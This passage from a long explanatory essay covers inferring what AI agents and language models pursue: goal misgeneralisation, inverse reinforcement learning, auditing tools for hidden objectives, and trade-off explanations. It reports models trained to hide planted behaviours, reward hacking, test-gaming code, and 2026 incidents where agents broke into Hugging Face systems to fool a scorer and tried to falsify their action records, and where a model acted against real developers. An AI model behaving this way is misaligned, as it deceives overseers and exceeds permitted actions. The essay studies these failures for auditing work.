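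Even "run to the end" was only one reading of the behaviour, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached that wall, it went through and kept going right.

It is difficult to predict which goal an agent will learn. In a maze experiment by the same team, an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in their mazes. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, gave some of them a second stage of training on a different object, and then offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects.

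These agents had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each of 108 agents. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. So someone who knew only the most recent training objective would have got these agents' goals partly wrong.

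Language models can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and their reasoning no longer matched the options they chose. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this behaviour, though unevenly.

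*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why such failures are hard to avoid with ordinary training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce that agent, which could do badly after release if the two goals require different behaviour in most levels there.

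Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. For example, the adversary moves the coin if the agent ignores it. They prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case shortfall is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the intended goal, whatever mix of levels it meets. The method doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance, but the reward has to be right on the unusual levels, and the developers have to be able to generate them. In experiments, current versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

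### Preferences and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is optimal, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

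For the agent that goes to B and stays there, at least three combinations work.

| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses the option that pays most | B pays more than A |
| Chooses the option that pays least | A pays more than B |
| Goes to B whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the coin game, because observing the agent in more environments may not resolve it. For example, an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants will keep doing so in new environments, so it will still look like an agent that wants the opposite.

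Their main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying the planner to the reward function gives back the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. The three combinations in the table are close to this minimum because they need only a few instructions beyond the policy. A sensible account of a person would also have to specify which of their actions are mistakes, which makes it longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so choosing by simplicity can't even separate what a person wants from what they want to avoid. The argument depends on the choice of programming language, and parts of it are only semi-formal, but only a rather contrived language would avoid its conclusion.

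Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people routinely work out each other's goals because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. One might be that a person who expresses regret has probably done something they did not want to do.

The coin game allows a milder version of the philosopher's example of an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Its walk through the wall would then be consistent both with skilfully running right and with trying to get the coin but wrongly treating the far right as the place to find it.

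### Whether an agent pursues its reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse the reward used in training with the goal the trained agent pursues.

Turner argues that reward can change a system during training without becoming something the system aims at. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those computations concerned the button, training has not strengthened any interest in the button.

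Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but people mostly care about other things.

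The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward, and its conclusion may not hold for other methods. The forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn the 2022 essay's assumption that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a later essay, Turner concedes that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though still not the default.

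As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered with its reward, but weaker evidence about what it wanted, because a model that cared about reward might also leave the function alone if it did not expect tampering to work. Turner accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody has a reliable way to test for them. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

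If Turner is right, finding the training objective is not enough to determine what an agent wants. Someone could read the coin game's code and correctly conclude that training rewarded coins, then apply inverse reinforcement learning to the agent's behaviour on the test levels and probably conclude, also correctly, that the agent wanted to go right.

### Watching the agent in more places

Amin and Singh reply that much of the ambiguity comes from watching an agent in only one environment. They describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x of a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. An experimenter can move the walls and find out that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

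An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments to work out an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each of these experiments halves the remaining uncertainty about all the states' rewards at once. With 100 states, 21 experiments would be enough to place every reward within 1% of the full range.

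From this, the experimenter can learn everything about the reward function except its scale and zero point, which don't affect behaviour. But the procedure assumes that the agent is optimal, and that its reward function stays the same throughout and depends on which state the agent is in, not on how it got there. The experimenter must also be able to build any environment, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. A model that conceals its objective, like the one in the 2025 auditing game, might not behave consistently across tests.

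An agent's mistakes can provide some of the information that observing it in extra environments would. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action and $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. They prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching such an agent under two different discount factors. Watching the agent in sufficiently different environments also works if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

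In the two-state world with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent chooses B 73% of the time under either reward. If $\gamma = 0$, so that only the next step matters to the agent, it still chooses B 73% of the time under reward 1, because B pays 1 more than A. Under reward 2, B pays 10 more, and the agent chooses it 99.995% of the time. An observer could then tell the two rewards apart, but only by knowing $\lambda$ and both discount factors, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn these about a chatbot. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

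### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. Researchers who study a network can also look at its activations, which may help them separate what it pursues from how well it plans.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to find its way to a goal on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If such an agent took a wrong turn, a researcher could check whether the map put the goal in the wrong place. If it did, that would suggest the agent was mistaken about the goal's location rather than pursuing a different goal, and the agent's path alone could not show this. But the researchers already knew what the goal was, so they knew what to probe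 for.

The coin agent shows how internal evidence can both help and mislead. Its training used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher near the end of the level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the agent was trying to get the coin and failing. However, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, while the actor ran straight through it. A researcher who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

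Looking inside the network therefore assumes that some part of it acts as a goal, and that the researcher can tell which part controls behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. That seems too pessimistic for the coin agent, because the wall test showed which component to trust. The worry is more reasonable for a large language model, which may have no separate component for goals.

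### Deciding without a single answer

People often don't need to identify a unique objective. Skalse and colleagues propose treating a set of candidate objectives as good enough if all of them lead to the same decision. A developer who will use the coin agent only on levels with the coin at the end doesn't need to know whether its objective is to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. If the developer plans to put coins elsewhere, the difference matters, and they can test the agent on levels where the two objectives would lead to different behaviour.

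The cholesterol system is similar, with low cholesterol and the highest dose as its two candidate goals. Both goals lead to the same prescription for patients who do best on the highest dose, but to different prescriptions for patients who would stop taking the pills at that dose and would do better on a moderate one. The hospital could avoid using the system for those patients, or test it on simulated patients like them, without first determining which goal the system has.

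This works only if the true goal is among the candidates or leads to the same decision as one of them. If the system had learned to copy what the patient's previous doctor prescribed, it might pass every test designed to separate the two goals on the hospital's list and then fail when a patient had no previous prescription.

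## Whether explanation tools find objectives that a model does not state

The hospital could test the cholesterol system for the goals on its list, but an auditor would most want a tool that finds goals nobody has thought to list. Auditors can already question a model and watch how it behaves, so such a tool is worth having only if it reveals something these simpler methods miss. The 2025 auditing game could not settle whether tools do this because it used only one test model, but researchers have since built hundreds more.

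### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others are rare. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained models not to confess it in two ways, which gives four versions of each behaviour. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used an automated questioner to extract confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove anything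 revealing. The weaker form of secrecy training taught models to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stronger form also taught them to avoid the original confessions.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It could always chat with the test model, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. These are the overall success rates that the study reports:

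| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text), with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
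| Records of 50 conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the steering uses the model's internals. The researchers also tried four internal tools: a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they would produce. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles and the second kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while the autoencoders and the logit lens helped little.

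The internal tools' effectiveness depended on how the researchers had trained the test model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

How well the best outside tools worked also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because these models continued the kind of text they had been trained on. The helper also lets the agent try many more prompts than the agent would write itself, which probably explains part of this method's lead. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

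### Clues that the agent did not use

A tool can show the right clue without improving the audit, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the expected tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Honesty steering was harmful because it led models to produce false confessions, which the agents then pursued.

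In other cases a tool made a large difference. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8, and with two of the outside tools it succeeded in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. When that model had to write the user's messages, it repeatedly wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

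These results measure a tool together with the agent that uses it. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue about programming contests, so a tool may score low even if its output contains useful information.

### When the model's explanation is missing or false

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tried to isolate what internal tools add. They point out that a tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule when the auditor could have learned the rule just by asking the model. To put a limit on a tool's contribution, let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new question $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve at predicting $Y$, then

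$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer beyond what the auditor already has. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help an ideal auditor. If it is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten facts about a case, but its decisions followed a hidden decision tree that used only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly and a third learned no explanation. The rest learned to give a confident but false explanation that cited only irrelevant facts.

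An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict 90 more. The agents all used the same language models and instructions, and differed only in the extra information they received. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
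| The model's own explanation, when prompted | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (a map of how features affect one another) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: a search through decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

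Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when it answered truthfully. When its explanation was missing or false, gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and no other internal method reliably helped. The gain was larger when the agent had less information; with three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points.

The last row of the table makes these gains harder to interpret. A simple search through decision trees consistent with the ten examples did nearly as well as relevance patching, without looking inside the model. The search relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. But its success shows that the agents could have learned more from the examples, so some of the benefit of gradients may have come from helping an imperfect agent rather than from information available only inside the model.

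Relevance patching did identify the facts that mattered. The agent's rule received a score combining how many of its facts were relevant with how many of the relevant facts it included. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% with no explanation to 78.4%. Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in the scores relevance patching gave to facts, but about 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was, such as a car's colour, whether or not the model used it. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found the same difference between information that is present and information that is used.

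### How the recipe changes the result

Researchers call these test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. A planted behaviour may be much easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the way researchers plant it could determine which tools succeed.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training recipes to plant each quirk in small models, producing 61 models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly all within 6 percentage points of a common reference model. Differences in how easily a tool found a quirk therefore had little to do with how strongly the model displayed it.

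The differences were still large, and the best recipe for one quirk or tool was often not the best for another. Szablewski and colleagues also tried to imitate how a quirk might arise in ordinary training by altering part of the data that had turned one of the models into a chatbot. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

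Another 96 models learned their quirks by imitating the answers of a quirky model. Oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time on those that imitated one of the trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary test models may be easy to interpret because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A model that learns from another model's everyday answers would not pick up that style.

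Their results also complicate Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that adding unrelated text to the training data makes traces fade. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

The tools did best when they could compare a model with an earlier version of itself, as Minder and colleagues did. This comparison is much less useful if the model acquired the goal during its main training, because there may be no earlier version that is otherwise similar.

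Test models can also be too damaged to test the tools fairly. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that some of the *Pando* models had lost ordinary abilities. In a sample of 80, general conversation scores averaged 85.7% of the original Gemma's, and the models' written reasoning on maths problems was often easy to distinguish from Gemma's. They retrained the same 80 rules into fresh copies by a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers instead of copying a single answer. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

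Some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando* may therefore be due to the test models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from the lottery study, where the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They caution that these links are only correlations. In their own medical test models, less damaged models revealed more about a planted racial bias but less about a planted gender bias.

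All the earlier success rates therefore reflect the particular recipes used to train the test models as well as the tools. Minder and colleagues' agent found the broad purpose of 91% of its test models, and an agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of runs, but neither figure is the chance of finding a hidden goal in a commercial model. There is no standard correction, since an artificial trace can make a tool look too good and a damaged model can make it look too bad. A tool that works across many recipes is a safer choice than one with a very high score on a single recipe, though the lottery study used models with only about a billion weights and its results may not carry over to larger ones.

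### Switching off a planted objective

A stronger demonstration than naming an objective is to find the features behind it and remove them. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, did this by looking for what a model does not share with its peers. They trained one set of features on four language models together, and then used those features to rebuild as much as possible of a fifth model's activations. If $h$ is the fifth model's activations, $z$ the shared features and $D$ the best linear map from one to the other, the remainder is

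$$r = h - Dz.$$

A sparse autoencoder trained on $r$ should then find features that are unusual in the fifth model. Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, this method's top-ranked feature matched the planted objective. In Mistral, the best match ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models. They did not run these two comparisons on Qwen.

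They then suppressed the six top-ranked directions while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers that expressed the planted objective fell from 100% to zero. This is good evidence that these directions together affect the behaviour, and most of the other audits have no comparable evidence.

This result is weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown objective. Wu and Che ranked features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on other prompts, so they had to know already which prompts to use. The models also promoted the dessert in every answer to those prompts, so anyone who read a few would have noticed. Suppression can also make answers generic, which may partly explain why the dessert disappeared.

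Wu and Che also applied the method to the ordinary version of Qwen, with nothing planted in it. The unusual features included some about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers on social issues that were framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, and had almost no effect on answers to 100 prompts about subjects such as maths and recipes. The features therefore seem to influence how Qwen discusses politics, but that does not mean Qwen has a political goal. They are also unusual only in comparison with the four other models, so the method would miss a tendency that all five share.

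### What moved the agents in two incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had planted this behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

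METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based this conclusion mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. Some of the agents' conduct supports it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions would have made little sense. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest when the intrusion produced nothing relevant to its task, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

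Agents wrote that the intrusion was outside their task but joined in anyway, probably both because they expected it to be useful and because they tended to help other agents. They may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate during some of their training.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' motives look more innocent than they were.

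In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real software developers during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model may have believed the developers were part of the exercise, or it may have known they were real and gone ahead anyway. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute describes the model as trying to solve the test's challenge, but calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

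Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by replaying such an incident and telling the model that its target is a real person with no connection to the test. If attacks became rarer, that would suggest that the model had mistaken the target for part of the exercise.

If attacks did not become rarer, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model may not have believed what it was told. If it suspected a test, it might have treated "this person is real" as part of the test. UK AISI has acknowledged a related problem in its tests for sabotage of safety research, where it could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

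A false belief is a plausible explanation for four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of motive in the Hugging Face incident, but a model's account of its reasons can be wrong. The *Pando* models that had learned false explanations gave them confidently, and an agent that used those explanations did slightly worse than an agent given no explanations. Those models learned to mislead on purpose, but Zhong and colleagues note that ordinary models can also give fluent reasons that do not match the computation behind their answers.

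The medical models of Wang and colleagues are a more natural test, because their training rewarded only the choice of a biased answer and did not target the reasoning. One model had learned to favour low doses for Asian patients. When the researchers asked such models to think step by step, the reasoning sometimes mentioned the bias. The more often it did, the better an auditor without internal tools could identify the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79). So reasoning can reveal a bias that nobody trained the model to disclose. But reasoning that omits the bias may look just as complete, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone that something is missing.

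Models have less reason to disguise their reasoning if they do not expect anyone to grade it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check it. They showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. METR suggests that they may have lacked this interest because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the reasoning is fairly credible evidence in this case, but would be much less so if developers began to reward models for reasoning that looks good.

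The best way to test a stated motive is to change the fact it depends on. If the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, then agents who knew how it worked from the start should have been much less likely to break in. METR could not try this, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and would not let even its own researchers use it.

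## Whether explanations can show the trade-offs an optimisation made

Most systems pursue competing objectives, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim counted trade-offs among the reasons for wanting explanations. To explain a trade-off, a method has to show how much of one objective the system gave up for another. Even a complete list of the objectives of the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not show how much weight they gave to staying within their task relative to fooling the scorer.

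### Reading a weight from a choice

Suppose a hospital can lower the risk of complications by spending more on each patient. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option improves one objective without worsening another. Spending $3,000 for a risk of 0.5% is not on the frontier if the hospital can achieve the same risk for $2,000. Let $c$ be the cost per patient in thousands of dollars, and suppose the lowest risk achievable at that cost is $1/c$ per cent.

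A common way to choose a point on the frontier is to minimise a weighted sum of the objectives:

$$w\,c + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{c}.$$

The sum is smallest where its derivative, $w - (1-w)/c^2$, is zero, so the system spends

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}.$$

An observer can infer the weight $w$ from what the system spends. If the system spends $2,000 per patient, then $(1-w)/w = 4$, so $w = 0.2$. With that weight, the sum is 0.8 at $2,000 and 1.0 at both $1,000 and $4,000.

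The weight on cost depends on the units, so it does not show that cost counts for a fifth of the decision. If the hospital records cost in hundreds of dollars, the same choice implies a weight of about 0.024. The exchange rate does not change. At this point on the frontier, the system treats $1,000 as worth a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

Even the exchange rate holds only at the point the system chose. A system told to get the risk down to 0.5% as cheaply as possible would also spend $2,000. If a new drug halved the risk at every level of spending, the weighted-sum system would spend about $1,410 and reach a risk of 0.35%, while the fixed-target system would spend $1,000 and stay at 0.5%.

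The calculation also assumes that the system chose well. A system that weights cost and risk equally but overestimates the risk fourfold would also spend $2,000. The observer would then infer a weight of 0.2 when the true weight is 0.5. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from mistakes.

Some reasonable choices are not optimal under any weighting of the objectives. Suppose a hospital must pick one of three plans and scores each for cost and risk from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

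| Plan | Cost | Risk | Sum if $w=0.3$ | Sum if $w=0.5$ | Sum if $w=0.7$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

All three plans are on the frontier, but B never has the lowest sum. It beats A only if $w$ is below 4/9, and C only if $w$ is above 5/9. The frontier curves inwards at B, and a weighted sum can't select such a point. A system that tries to keep its worse score as low as possible would choose B, and an observer who assumed a weighted sum would think it had made a mistake. (If the hospital could give half its patients A and half C, it would average 5.5 on both scores and have no reason to choose B.)

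### Splitting an agent's predictions by type of reward

If an agent keeps its objectives separate, people don't have to infer how it weights them. Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions by their Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent predicts if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that a single Q-value combines everything that counted for and against an action.

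In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting it. A designer first divides the reward into types that people can understand. In a simple game that Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, use as an example, the types are the rewards for each fruit and the cost of lightning. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

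$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The parts describe the same future only if each is estimated on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing by the total. If a robot's time estimate were based on always driving fast and its safety estimate on always driving slowly, their sum would describe a journey that cannot happen.

To explain a choice, the method subtracts the Q-values of a rejected action from those of the chosen one, type by type. Here are invented numbers for a robot that chose full speed over half speed:

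| Type of reward | Full speed minus half speed |
| --- | --- |
| Arriving early | +5 |
| Saving battery | +1 |
| Avoiding collisions | −3 |
| Not disturbing people | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

The full list is hard to read when there are many types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore introduced minimal sufficient explanations, which keep only enough of the advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, arriving early is enough by itself, because 5 is more than 3 + 1.

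These numbers explain the choice in a strong sense, because the agent chose by adding them up. But they are predictions, so they may be wrong. They also cover only the types the designer thought of, so for the cholesterol system they would still leave out adherence.

People also find the numbers hard to use. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game, with bar charts of the separate values, maps of what the agent was attending to, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. A follow-up, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calls the combination "far from a panacea". It demanded a lot of mental effort, and in some situations the people who had it were the worst at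 predicting the agent's next action.

The method may be more useful to designers than to the public. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to a broad class of learning algorithms and uses the separate values to find out why an agent is learning badly. More recently, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) splits predictions by time, so that a user can see what the agent expects at each future step after a given action. This could show, for instance, that a robot accepts a risk of collision at the next corner in order to finish a long trip early.

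### Comparing a plan with its rivals

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a whole plan instead of a single action. In their example, a robot crosses a building, and its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the method looks for a route on the Pareto frontier that does better on it than the chosen route. The user then reads what the robot would have gained and lost by taking each alternative, and that the planner rejected it because the gain was not worth the loss. The user also learns if no route does better on an objective.

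Each comparison also limits what the weights could be. In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it has 0.4 more expected collisions. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot must treat one collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of delay. If it also rejected a route that took ten minutes longer and had 0.2 fewer expected collisions, it must treat one collision as no worse than 50 minutes of delay. When there are only a few routes to choose from, the choice can reveal only a range like this.

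Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each received a price list, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half also saw the explanations. The study's statistical model implies these rates of correct answers for a typical person and question:

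| | Route was the best available | A better route existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

The paper reports that explanations made people 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is the ratio of the odds, and the probability rose by a smaller factor. The improvement was still large, especially when the robot's priorities differed from the user's. In those cases, people without explanations were correct less than half the time, but were about as confident as when the route was right.

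It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. The other group saw no alternative routes, so a plain list of alternatives might have worked as well as the robot's reasons for rejecting them. Participants also knew their exact prices, whereas few people could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid disturbing an office.

### Separate scores for a chatbot's answers

Chatbot developers can also train with a reward model that scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 6 for safety, and another scores 6 for helpfulness and 8 for safety. With equal weights, the first wins by 7.5 to 7. If safety counts for 70%, the second wins by 7.4 to 6.9. Anyone who can see the scores and weights can tell which quality decided the result.

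*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called Rule Based Rewards. The method breaks a developer's rules into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains profanity", and combines these with explicit rules for ranking answers.

This makes the training objective easier to read, but the chatbot may have learned something else, like the agent that was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the right. The labels can also mislead. If the "helpfulness" score mostly rewards long answers, the weights actually trade safety against length. Developers could check whether the chatbot learned the intended trade-off by training copies with different weights and seeing whether their answers change accordingly.

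### Exchange rates fitted to a chatbot's choices

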